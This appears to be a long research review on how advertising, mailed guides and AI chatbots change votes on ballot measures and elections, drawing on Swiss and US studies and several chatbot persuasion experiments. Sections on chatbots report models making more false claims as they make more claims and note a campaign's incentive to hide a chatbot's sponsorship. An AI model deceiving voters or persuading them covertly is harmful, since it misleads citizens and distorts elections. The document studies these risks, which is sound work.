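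Aspuru and Navarro compared neighbouring counties in the same state for the 50 US ballot measures with the most television advertising between 2010 and 2020. When one side aired 1,000 more advertisements than the other, its margin was about 1.1 percentage points larger. Because a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, this is a gain of about half a percentage point in that side's share of the vote.

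In the border counties, an extra advertisement against a measure had about twice the effect of one in favour, but across all counties the effects were almost equal. The study is a preliminary draft and assumes that the thousandth advertisement works as well as the first. Its results support the newer view that spending in favour of a measure can work, but leave open whether spending against one works better.

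### Newspaper advertising in 323 Swiss votes

Most of this American work concerns measures on which the state government stays in the background. The Swiss government takes a side in every federal vote, and its allies in parliament usually campaign with it, which should reduce the effect of spending. Campaigns still spend considerable sums. In a 2009 vote on the free movement of people with the European Union, newspaper advertisements and posters cost 2.20 francs per registered voter, according to Jaquet and colleagues. Spending came to 4.88 francs per voter in California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage and 0.87 francs in the Brexit campaign.

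Jaquet and colleagues studied 323 federal votes held between 1981 and 2019. Swiss campaigns did not have to publish their budgets in those years, so the researchers counted advertisements in six daily newspapers during the last four weeks before each vote. To gauge the expected result, they added up the vote shares of the parties that shared the government's recommendation. The government's opponents did better when they advertised more. The government camp's advertising had no detectable effect, even after allowing for the parties' positions.

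A canton-by-canton analysis of 60 votes from 2013 to 2019 gave a different result. It used more than 60 newspapers and 1,560 cantonal results to compare how the same proposal fared in places with different amounts of advertising. An additional 1,000 francs in a canton raised the vote for the side that spent it, by about 0.05 percentage points for the government side and about 0.09 for the challengers. On average, the government side spent 41,000 francs per canton and the challengers 16,100.

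Each extra franc adds less than the one before, so the effect is easier to understand in proportions. The estimates imply that a camp that doubled its advertising in a canton would gain roughly one percentage point. The same model predicts a difference of about five points if a party with a quarter of the vote changed its recommendation, though part of that difference may exist because parties tend to join the popular side.

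Challengers probably gain more from advertising because voters are less likely to have heard their case. The government's position appears in the official booklet, and its camp usually spends about twice as much. Jaquet and colleagues also found that the government side gained less from each extra franc as its financial lead grew. Initiatives and referendums showed the same pattern.

A single percentage point rarely decides a Swiss vote, but it would have reversed the national majority for the corporate liability initiative in 2020. For most other votes, these estimates suggest that a moderate financial advantage could decide the result only if the parties were divided or the public was evenly split.

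### The Oregon mailings

All these studies rely on statistical corrections for the choices campaigns make. Rogers and Middleton avoided this problem by randomly selecting who received a campaign's material. They worked with Defend Oregon, a political action committee (an organisation that raises money to influence elections). In 2008 it planned to post most households a guide to the state's twelve ballot measures, urging a yes vote on four and a no vote on eight.

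Rogers and Middleton selected 700 small and medium-sized precincts (the areas in which Oregon counts votes) with a total of 320,921 registered voters. They randomly assigned 500 precincts to receive the guides and 200 to receive none, then compared official results instead of relying on a survey. Both groups experienced the rest of the campaign, so the difference between their results shows what the guides added to it.

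Defend Oregon had already tailored its message, using commercial data to predict each household's politics. In the treatment precincts, it sent 51% of the targeted households a guide designed to look especially even-handed, another 31% a guide about government waste and taxes, and 14% a progressive version that named the committee's well-known partners. Many families with children also received a guide about education. Households received 1.2 guides on average.

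The guides shifted the margin in the intended direction on ten of the twelve measures. The table gives six examples, with the margin calculated as the yes vote minus the no vote, in percentage points.

| Measure | Committee's advice | Statewide margin | Estimated effect of the guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54: voting age in school board elections | Yes | +41.0 | +0.6 |
| 57: longer sentences and drug treatment | Yes | +21.7 | +4.2 |
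| 58: limits on teaching in other languages | No | −12.2 | −4.9 |
| 61: minimum sentences for theft and drug crimes | No | −2.1 | −5.0 |
| 63: building work without a permit | No | −8.0 | −2.5 |
| 64: penalties for political use of public resources | No | −1.0 | −5.1 |

The estimate for Measure 63 is small enough that chance could explain it, but the other nine effects are clear. Votes on Measure 54 and another uncontested measure hardly changed. Only one version of the guide mentioned them, and both passed easily.

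The effect on Measures 61 and 64 was larger than their margins of defeat, so Rogers and Middleton conclude that both would probably have passed without the mailed guides. This assumes that the guides also worked in the larger precincts, which the experiment left out. Within the experiment, the effect did not depend on precinct size, and even half the measured effect would have reversed both results.

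Turnout and the number of voters who left measures blank did not change, so the guides must have worked mainly by changing how people voted. They persuaded roughly one to three people in every hundred, measured in votes rather than margin. They worked both for and against measures, which contradicts the old belief that yes campaigns waste their money. Seven donors supplied 80% of the committee's 2008 budget, so grassroots funding was not essential.

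Oregon suited such a campaign because everyone there votes by post, so people could fill in the ballot with the guide beside them. The guides looked factual and gave short, clear recommendations on a dozen questions. Rogers and Middleton suggest that voters surrounded by political advertising may have welcomed a convenient summary. If so, the guides succeeded partly because voters used them as a cue.

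At an assumed 75 cents per mailing, the campaign cost about $1.84 for each vote added to the margin on each measure. The figure is that low because each mailing covered twelve measures. A guide with the same effect on only one measure would have cost about $22 per vote. Sending the guides to all 1.2 million targeted households would have cost about $1.1 million.

Other experiments also suggest that ballot measures are easier to influence than general elections. A 2018 review by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. The average effect in general elections was not distinguishable from zero, according to *How People Make Up their Minds* (Barbieri, 2025), a University of Geneva dissertation. Campaigns did change votes in primaries and on ballot measures, where party loyalty gives voters less guidance. The Oregon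 experiment also tested campaigning on ballot measures, so the review may partly reflect the same evidence.

### How much advertising people need to see

Many experiments test a single advertisement, while a real campaign repeats its messages for weeks. Barbieri examined the effect of this repetition during the 2023 campaign over the Swiss climate law. He used a survey of people interviewed before the campaign, once during the last forty days, and after the vote. Respondents named the newspaper and the online news source they read most. He counted the advertisements for and against the law that each source had carried in the two weeks before the second interview, and adjusted for how often the respondent read it.

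The analysis included 2,060 people who had decided by the second interview. The table shows the estimated chance that they supported the law, depending on what they had intended before the campaign and how much advertising their news sources carried.

| Intention before the campaign | Advertising for a yes: none → most | Advertising for a no: none → most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 84% → 91% | 85% → 66% |
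| Undecided | 56% → 74% | 58% → 29% |
| No | 21% → 34% | 23% → 9% |

These differences are much larger than those in Oregon, but they are between no exposure and the highest exposure in the sample. People exposed to only a few advertisements hardly changed their views. Barbieri notes that about half the population saw none in the two weeks before their interview and only a small share saw more than six, although this was one of the more intense Swiss campaigns of the decade. The large effect on this small group would therefore have added little to the national result.

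*The impact of political advertising on voting behavior* (Zumofen, 2016), a Swiss master's thesis, compared pairs of politically similar cantons in popular votes between 2013 and 2015. Newspaper advertising had no significant effect overall, but it did have one in votes with more than 1,200 advertisements. Those were also the closest races, so the effect may be due to closeness as well as the volume of advertising.

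Barbieri found that the most sophisticated voters, measured by interest in politics and knowledge of the law, responded by far the most to advertising, while the least sophisticated barely reacted. With no advertising, the most sophisticated voters who had been undecided had an estimated 58% chance of supporting the law. That chance fell to 6% with the maximum advertising against the law and rose to 99% with the maximum in favour. Following Zaller's theory, Barbieri had expected moderately sophisticated voters to be the easiest to persuade.

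This seems to conflict with Sciarini and Tresch's finding that poorly informed voters follow whichever side dominates the advertising. The measure of exposure may explain the conflict. Barbieri knew which advertisements had appeared in a person's newspaper, but not whether the person had looked at them. People interested in politics probably noticed more of them, and would then appear easier to persuade even if each advertisement they noticed affected them no more than it affected anyone else. The balance of the climate campaign, in which 52% of the advertisements were in favour, may be a weaker explanation, because 672 of the 1,187 respondents whose news sources had carried any of the advertisements in the two weeks before their interview had sources that carried only one side.

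Barbieri also could not assign newspapers at random. Advertisers choose papers whose readers seem open to persuasion, and those readers may already have been moving towards one side. When he gave more weight to recent advertisements, the effect of the yes advertising disappeared, but the effect of the no advertising remained. The estimates of 6% and 99% depend on the few people with very high exposure, so they are better evidence that sophisticated voters can be persuaded than of how many of them a campaign would persuade.

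### Political advertising on Facebook and Instagram

On social media, a campaign can choose who sees its advertisements, whereas a newspaper advertisement reaches every reader of the paper. For *The Direct Democracy Paradox*, Capozzi (2025) collected about 40,000 political advertisements that ran in Switzerland on Meta's Facebook and Instagram between January 2021 and September 2025. He removed those shown mainly to people in other countries, which left 34,559. These cost more than 4.5 million francs and were seen about 560 million times.

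The parties' advertisements reached different people. The odds that a viewer was male were 36% higher for the Swiss People's Party's advertisements than for all the others. The Greens' audience leaned towards women by 27%, and the Social Democrats' by 13%. The Swiss People's Party reached more older people, while the Greens were the only party with a large audience aged 18 to 24.

Audiences also varied by language region. The Social Democrats, for instance, reached mostly older people in French-speaking cantons but younger people in Italian-speaking Ticino. These figures cover each party's advertisements in general, including those for the 2023 federal election. They also cannot show whether the party or Meta chose the audience, because Meta's delivery system also selects viewers. A party that pays to reach all adults may still reach mainly young women if they are the most likely to click.

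Capozzi then used a language model to identify which advertisements concerned a popular vote and which side they took. Spending and views rose in the 30 days before voting days and dropped immediately afterwards. Proposals with more "yes" advertising relative to "no" advertising were more likely to pass, with a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Views of "no" advertisements had no significant link with rejection.

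The correlation does not prove that the yes advertising won these votes. A popular proposal attracts donors and volunteers who pay for advertising, and it would probably pass without the advertising. Capozzi makes the same point and adds that a yes campaign needs considerable public support from the start to overcome status quo bias. The finding also rests on no more than 42 votes. Researchers could separate popularity from persuasion if Meta withheld a campaign's advertisements from randomly chosen areas and they compared the official results, as Rogers and Middleton did in Oregon.

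### If AI makes messages cheaper but not attention

AI can cut the cost of writing and translating campaign material to almost nothing, but a campaign must still pay for postage and advertising space. A campaign that spends 10% of its budget on producing messages and 90% on delivering them could buy 11% more advertising if production became free. The Swiss newspaper estimates imply that the extra advertising would gain it less than a fifth of a percentage point.

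Reaching people costs far more than that saving. By Capozzi's totals, 1,000 views cost about 8 francs. Showing an advertisement ten times to each of Switzerland's 5.6 million eligible voters would cost about 450,000 francs, even if all of them used Facebook or Instagram. That is close to the 498,000 francs that Jaquet and colleagues estimate challengers spent on an average campaign. Barbieri's results suggest that a small budget spread thinly over the whole electorate would change few votes.

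Better messages could matter more than cheaper ones. If testing had made the Oregon guides a quarter more persuasive, an effect of five points would have grown to more than six at no extra postage cost. That increase exceeds the margin by which Measure 64 failed. Whether AI can make advertisements or chatbot conversations that much more persuasive is a separate question from how much money it saves. If both sides used the same tools, their gains would partly cancel out.

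The savings matter most to groups that previously could not afford a campaign. A small committee can now produce professional material without hiring an agency, which may make it worthwhile to campaign on minor proposals that parties ignore. Its opponents may not have prepared a reply, and Jaquet and colleagues' results suggest that challengers gain more from each franc they spend than the government camp does. The committee would still have to pay to reach voters, and spending limits or disclosure rules would apply to that spending.

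An organisation can avoid this cost if people share its messages for free or if it controls many fake accounts, although neither guarantees that undecided voters will see the messages. AI assistants reach voters without this cost because voters come to them with their own questions. Estimates based on newspaper advertisements and mailings are therefore weak evidence of how far a biased or mistaken answer from a widely used assistant could shift a vote.

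## How far persuasive chatbots move opinion on policy questions

Researchers have tested how far chatbots shift opinion by having language models argue with thousands of paid participants, mostly about candidates or general policy statements. One of these experiments was about a real ballot measure.

### The Massachusetts vote on psychedelics

In November 2024, Massachusetts voters rejected Question 4, an initiative to legalise and regulate certain psychedelic drugs. In the week before the vote, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran an experiment on the measure with 501 people, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025).

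Participants read an explanation of Question 4, rated their position from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes) and wrote their reasons. A language model received these reasons and a score for the participant's support, and was instructed to persuade the participant towards yes or no. It had to write short messages in everyday language and tailor its arguments to what the participant had written. The control group talked with a chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs.

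The researchers first divided people by their starting position, because someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to move towards yes. They randomly assigned strong opponents to the Yes chatbot or the control, and strong supporters to the No chatbot or the control. Everyone in between talked with either the Yes or the No chatbot, with no control group.

| Starting position | Comparison | People | Difference afterwards | Margin of error (95%) |
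|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents (below 20) | Yes chatbot and control | 99 | 14.8 points towards yes | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| Middle group (20 to 80) | Yes chatbot and No chatbot | 193 | 22.7 points apart | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Strong supporters (above 80) | No chatbot and control | 209 | 5.6 points towards no | 2.3 to 8.9 |

The middle group's figure is the largest partly because it compares two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. In the fitted estimates, a person who started at 50 ended at about 39 after talking with the No chatbot and about 62 after talking with the Yes chatbot. If such people would otherwise have stayed at 50, each chatbot moved them 11 or 12 points.

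Votes in the middle group are also the easiest to change, since a strong opponent who moved by the average amount would still be well below 50. Lin and colleagues do not report voting intentions for Question 4, so the number of votes the chatbots would have changed is unknown.

The conversations also affected some related opinions. In the middle group, the two chatbots left people 8.9 points apart on legalising drugs in general and 5.3 points apart on synthetic drugs, but made no detectable difference to views on cannabis. Participants who only wanted to please the researchers would probably not have changed their answers so selectively.

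The chatbots did this without making many false statements. Another AI model checked their claims and gave them a median accuracy score of 90 out of 100, with no significant difference between the two sides. In a separate test on 207 online articles, a model from the same company agreed with professional fact-checkers at least as closely as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

All three main results are statistically significant, but the groups are small. In the review file that *Nature* published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee cited the 99 strong opponents as an example. The true effect on them could plausibly range from modest to very large. The experiment also tested only one ballot measure, on a subject that most people can at least picture, so the result might be different for a technical tax reform.

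### Why the effect was smaller in the US presidential race

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before three elections. In each, some participants talked with a chatbot supporting one leading candidate, and others with a chatbot supporting the rival. The table shows how far apart the two groups were afterwards. The last column gives a lower and a higher figure, one for each candidate.

| Vote | People compared | Gap on the 0–100 scale | Gap in voting intention (percentage points) |
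|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.2 and 3.1 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 | 8.4 and 9.8 |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 523 | 9.9 | 6.3 and 9.5 |
| Massachusetts Question 4, middle group | 193 | 22.7 | Not reported |

The measured persuasive effect of chatbots was about eight times as large on the Massachusetts ballot measure as in the US presidential race. Some of that gap may reflect who was counted, because the Massachusetts figure leaves out everyone with strong views, while the candidate experiments included committed supporters of both sides.

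A rough calculation makes the results comparable. It assumes that the Yes chatbot would not have moved strong supporters and that the No chatbot would not have moved strong opponents. Weighting the three Massachusetts results by group size gives a gap of about 14 points for the whole sample. That is 11 points more than in the US presidential race, but only 4 points more than in Canada and Poland.

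About 7 of those 11 points therefore also appear as a gap between two candidate elections, so the difference between measures and candidates cannot explain them. That difference could explain the other 4, but with so few participants, a 4-point gap is about as large as the margin of error.

Most of the difference more likely arose because Americans had already made up their minds about Donald Trump and, to a lesser extent, Kamala Harris. In their replies to the referees, Lin and colleagues suggest that participants had already heard so much about Trump that further facts had little effect. They describe the effects in Canada, in Poland and on the ballot measure as similar in size.

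The experiments differed in other ways too. Everyone in Canada and Poland discussed policy, but half of the US participants discussed the candidates' personal qualities, which moved them less. Among the US participants who discussed policy, the gap was about 3.8 points. The US chatbots also had to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. No experiment has varied only how settled people's opinions were.

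If prior knowledge is the main cause, a popular vote is not necessarily easier to influence than an election. Swiss voters who have decided on asylum several times may respond more like Americans choosing a president, while opinions of a little-known candidate may be as easy to change as opinions of an unfamiliar tax proposal. The review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* further supports this view. Across the candidate experiments, opinions shifted less among people who were more involved in politics and more among those with greater trust in AI.

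### Results across 707 political issues

A much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, covered 707 political issues and used 19 language models in more than 91,000 conversations. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises its results together with those of Lin and colleagues, whose article Vargiu and Nai had reviewed for *Nature*.

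Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Further training made more difference than size. Tuning models specifically for persuasion made them up to 50% more effective. A model that combined all the successful methods shifted opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

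The most persuasive models gave the most information. In practice, this means claims that someone could check against evidence, such as a figure for what a reform would cost. A model can answer a single doubt with several such claims in a few seconds.

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues tested how much facts matter to persuasion by telling some chatbots not to use them. The gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. But the instruction, which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing", also ruled out rational argument and critical thinking, so some of the drop may have come from making the chatbot worse in general.

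Personal tailoring seems to matter less. When the Polish chatbots were not allowed to adapt their arguments to each person, their effect did not change significantly. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive exchanges were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Campaigns may therefore not need detailed data about each voter. The paper's result also raises the possibility that a long, well-informed leaflet could have much of the effect of a conversation, if people read it.

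### Chatbots compared with campaign videos

Chatbots add a new risk only if they persuade people better than the methods campaigns already use. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with short campaign videos, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The two policy questions were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents.

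In the first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots increased support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots increased opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video.

The minimum-wage comparison is the weaker of the two. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took their estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. That study, which used an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

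The chatbots also had more opportunity to persuade, since they wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, several times what a speaker can say in a 30-second video. Part of their lead may come from holding people's attention for longer.

The size of the video's effect is a reason for caution in applying survey results to real campaigns. In a survey, one short video changed the stated opinion of more than 13 people in 100, while the Oregon mailings changed the votes of roughly one to three in 100. Everyone in a survey receives the message and answers immediately afterward. The ratio of the chatbots' effect to the videos' effect, about 1.5 to 2.3, may therefore be a better guide to a real campaign than either effect alone, though nobody has confirmed that it holds outside surveys.

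In the second experiment, run in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 had the smallest, at 11.8. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were in between.

All four models moved opinion further when they argued for the two policies (17 to 26 points) than against them (8 to 12 points). Status quo bias should produce the opposite pattern. But supporters and opponents are different people, and one group may have been easier to persuade. Still, the result gives no evidence that chatbots are useful only for spreading doubt.

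The chatbots carried out their task in every conversation except one in the second experiment, when Claude discussed both sides instead of arguing for one. A campaign that wanted a chatbot to argue about these two policies would not have needed to bypass any safeguard or train its own model.

Chen and colleagues also told the models to persuade with information, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study. This brought no overall improvement. It helped the Claude and Grok models but greatly weakened OpenAI's, with GPT-5's effect falling from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations were more persuasive when they urged people to take action, such as calling their representative, but not noticeably more so when they cited more sources and numbers.

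These findings do not necessarily contradict the earlier ones. The ratings measured how prominent sources and numbers were in a conversation, not how many claims it contained, and a model may use many facts without being told to. Still, the findings suggest that telling a model to be more factual is an unreliable way to make it persuasive.

### Chatbots compared with expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best human persuaders still do better than a chatbot, using ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with either a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

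The human persuaders had strong incentives, since the best performer in most groups won £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the questions themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasion effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
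| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They began to use more facts, but their improvement was not statistically significant. No individual persuader in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

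The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, close to the 11 or 12 points for a person in the middle on Question 4. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI models' lead over humans was somewhat larger among participants who knew little about the subject (7.0 points) than among better-informed ones (5.4 points).

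Hackenburg and colleagues then made some of the models wait about as long and write as briefly as a human debater, who typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Without these limits, an AI produced 294 words almost at once. With them, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell much more than their ratings of how well the chatbot understood them.

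The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. This is only a correlation, and the speed limit changed the length and timing of messages as well as the number of claims. Even so, the two results together make volume a much more likely source of AI's advantage than eloquence or psychological skill.

An AI-written advertisement has room for only one or two claims, so it loses most of the advantage of making many claims over a conversation. A chatbot also loses most of that advantage if voters leave after its first answer.

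In another experiment, an AI model and professional fundraisers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers. AI persuasion can therefore affect what people do with their own money. However, an earlier experiment that included petition-signing suggests that a message's effect on opinions poorly predicts its effect on actions.

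### More claims, less accuracy

If nine out of ten of a chatbot's claims were accurate, a conversation with 37 claims would contain about four false ones. According to Vargiu and Nai, the methods that made models most persuasive in the *Science* study also made them less accurate, and the models that gave the most information made the most errors.

The falsehoods do not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. David Rand, an author of both 2025 studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are no more compelling than the truth. In the candidate experiments by Lin and colleagues, the chatbot that supported Trump was far less accurate than the one that supported Harris, but no more persuasive. A simpler explanation for them is that a model pushed to produce more claims runs out of well-supported ones.

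Accuracy does not seem to help persuasion. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues analysed, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with opinion change. The share of false claims was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

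A campaign has little to lose with the voters it talks to if its chatbot gets facts wrong. An opponent can challenge a false figure in a debate or a newspaper, but nobody else sees a private conversation. The problem is probably worst when a proposal is unfamiliar and technical.

### What participants knew and chose

Lin and colleagues told participants in the US presidential experiment that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, which a campaign could not honestly say about its own chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of messages. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. An openly partisan chatbot might therefore persuade people less than the experiments suggest, which gives a campaign a reason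 to hide its sponsorship.

The Massachusetts experiment also had no group that saw endorsements or party recommendations alongside the chatbot's arguments. Endorsements greatly reduced the effect of ballot wording in Burnett and Kogan's study, and they might reduce a chatbot's effect too.

Experiments with paid participants also cannot show how many voters would choose to talk with a campaign's chatbot. In reply to a referee, Lin and colleagues accept that it would be a major challenge to get voters to do so, especially the opponents who respond most to the chatbot.

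### How much of the effect lasts

Lin and colleagues measured persistence only in the US presidential experiment. When they questioned participants again more than a month later, an average of 34% of the change measured immediately after the conversation remained. About 16% of the people they contacted did not reply. If all of them had returned to their original opinions, the figure would be 25%.

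Even this evidence is uncertain. Lin and colleagues directly compared people who had talked with the two opposing chatbots and found that the remaining gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of the original. They could not distinguish this remaining gap from zero, because the sample was smaller and the initial effect was so small.

Nobody questioned the Massachusetts participants again. If a third of the effect on the middle group had also lasted a month, each chatbot's shift of 11 or 12 points would have shrunk to about 4. But opinions on an unfamiliar measure may fade faster than opinions about a president because people have less reason to hold on to them, or more slowly if little new information arrives.

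In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 replied. The AI models' effect on opinions about policy questions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Given these results, a single conversation is a poor way to change public opinion permanently. The change doesn't need to last nearly as long to affect a popular vote, since a campaign can contact people in the last few days before they fill in their ballots.

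## When a persuasion effect changes a result

Good timing helps a campaign only if its message reaches enough people who will vote. A leaflet that reaches every household and persuades one reader in fifty might change a result, but a chatbot that persuades one in five users will not if almost nobody talks to it.

### Reach, effect and persistence

A rough formula brings these quantities together:

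change in the Yes share = (reach × effect on vote choice × persistence) for the yes side − (reach × effect on vote choice × persistence) for the no side

Reach includes only people who receive the message and vote. The effect on vote choice is the number of extra votes for the campaign's side per 100 people reached, immediately after the message. Persistence here means the share of that effect left when people fill in their ballots.

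Suppose a Yes campaign reaches 5% of voters and raises support among them by 10 percentage points, and a third of that effect lasts until the vote. The Yes share then rises by 5% × 10 × 1/3, or about 0.17 points. If the proposal would otherwise have received 49%, the campaign would have to reach about 30% of voters to gain the one point needed for a tie.

With the same effect and persistence, even a campaign that reached every voter would gain only 3.3 points. That would not have reversed any of the four Swiss results of November 2026. The closest was the vote on arms exports, where opponents were 4.3 points short. Opponents would have needed to reach 43% of voters, even if they had reached them just before they voted and none of the effect had faded.

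The formula assumes that a message does not affect turnout and that people do not pass it on. It also assumes that the voters a campaign reaches respond like the participants in the experiment used to estimate the effect. The true effect would be smaller if a campaign's chatbot attracted mainly people who already supported the campaign.

According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), researchers generally accept that the effects of partisan media fade after one exposure and build up over several. The example assumes one contact per voter, so it may understate what a campaign gains by contacting the same people repeatedly.

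### A local vote with low turnout

In a town with 10,000 registered voters and 30% turnout, a proposal heading for 49% would get 1,470 votes in favour and 1,530 against, so 30 people would have to switch from no to yes for a tie. A campaign with a 10-point effect, one third of which persists, would have to reach 900 voters to switch that many.

In a Swiss federal vote with average turnout, the same 30% of voters is about 815,000 people. Volunteers could talk to 900 people, but this would take them 210 hours in total if each conversation lasted 14 minutes, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A chatbot could hold all 900 conversations at once for about $45, based on the computing cost of five cents per conversation that Chen, Kalla and colleagues recorded in 2025.

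Low turnout also makes contacting voters less efficient. If the campaign cannot tell who will vote, it has to reach 3,000 registered voters to find 900 who do. Mobilising supporters may then be easier than changing minds. The campaign could also tie the vote by getting 60 more supporters to vote, less than 1% of the town's non-voters.

### When both sides campaign

The table applies the formula to a yes campaign and a no campaign. Each entry gives reach, effect in percentage points and persistence.

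| Situation | Yes campaign | No campaign | Change in the Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the yes side is active | 30% × 10 × 1/3 | None | +1.0 point |
| Both sides are equally active | 30% × 10 × 1/3 | 30% × 10 × 1/3 | 0 |
| The yes side has a better chatbot | 30% × 12 × 1/3 | 30% × 10 × 1/3 | +0.2 points |
| The yes side reaches twice as many people | 60% × 10 × 1/3 | 30% × 10 × 1/3 | +1.0 point |
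| The yes side reaches people just before they vote | 30% × 10 × 1 | 30% × 10 × 1/3 | +2.0 points |

Two equal campaigns cancel out in the total, even though each has changed some votes. A chatbot that is a fifth more persuasive than its rival adds little, because the rival still offsets most of its effect. Timing makes the largest difference in the table, though a campaign can exploit it fully only if most people vote at about the same time. Where people vote by post over several weeks, some will have returned their ballots before the final messages arrive.

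Subtracting one campaign's effect from the other's is a simplification. The Swiss research on one-sided campaigns suggests that voters who have heard the opposing case may be harder to persuade than those who have heard only one side.

### How many people answer a campaign's chatbot

Before the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The messages invited them to ask questions of a virtual assistant that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 10,000 people responded, or about 1%. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* adds that the conversations took place in under three weeks.

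If the chatbot had gained 20 votes for every 100 people it talked with, and the effect had not faded, it would have added about 2,000 votes among the 1.1 million people contacted. Taylor won by a large margin anyway. The text messages may have affected some people who read them without replying, but they contained little of the information that makes chatbots persuasive.

Another company, Vector Political, reported a similar rate in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. It had sent 2.5 million text messages in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The company sells this service, so it has no obvious reason to understate the response.

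Social media advertising drew no better a response in a trial reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Advertisements on Meta's platforms offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, by the paper's estimate, 57,000 votes, or fewer than one for every 2,000 people who saw it.

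Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each vote gained, depending on how people were recruited, compared with $100 for video advertisements on YouTube. This ranking assumes that, outside a survey, the chatbot would keep all of its effect and the videos only 1%, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, a vote gained through video would cost about $7, far less than one gained through the chatbot.

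### The argument that exposure matters more

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues more generally that a message's total impact depends on how many people see it as well as how persuasive it is, and that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Most research leaves out exposure, because it shows people a message and measures how much they change their minds.

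The Oregon mailings changed only one to three votes in every hundred, but the campaign could send them to most households. A chatbot that talked to 1% of voters and changed 20 in every hundred of their votes would change 0.2 votes per hundred in the whole electorate. It would have to talk to 5% of voters to match the low end of the Oregon range.

The essay compares what typically happens online, so persuasiveness may still matter in some cases. Two campaigns with the same budget and audience may differ mainly in the quality of their messages. And a small change in the persuasiveness of a product with a very large audience can affect more votes than a highly persuasive chatbot with few users.

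Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that observers have overestimated generative AI's influence on elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more in 2024. A shorter version of their paper, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, gives the difficulty of reaching target audiences as one reason. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news, even if AI use becomes widespread.

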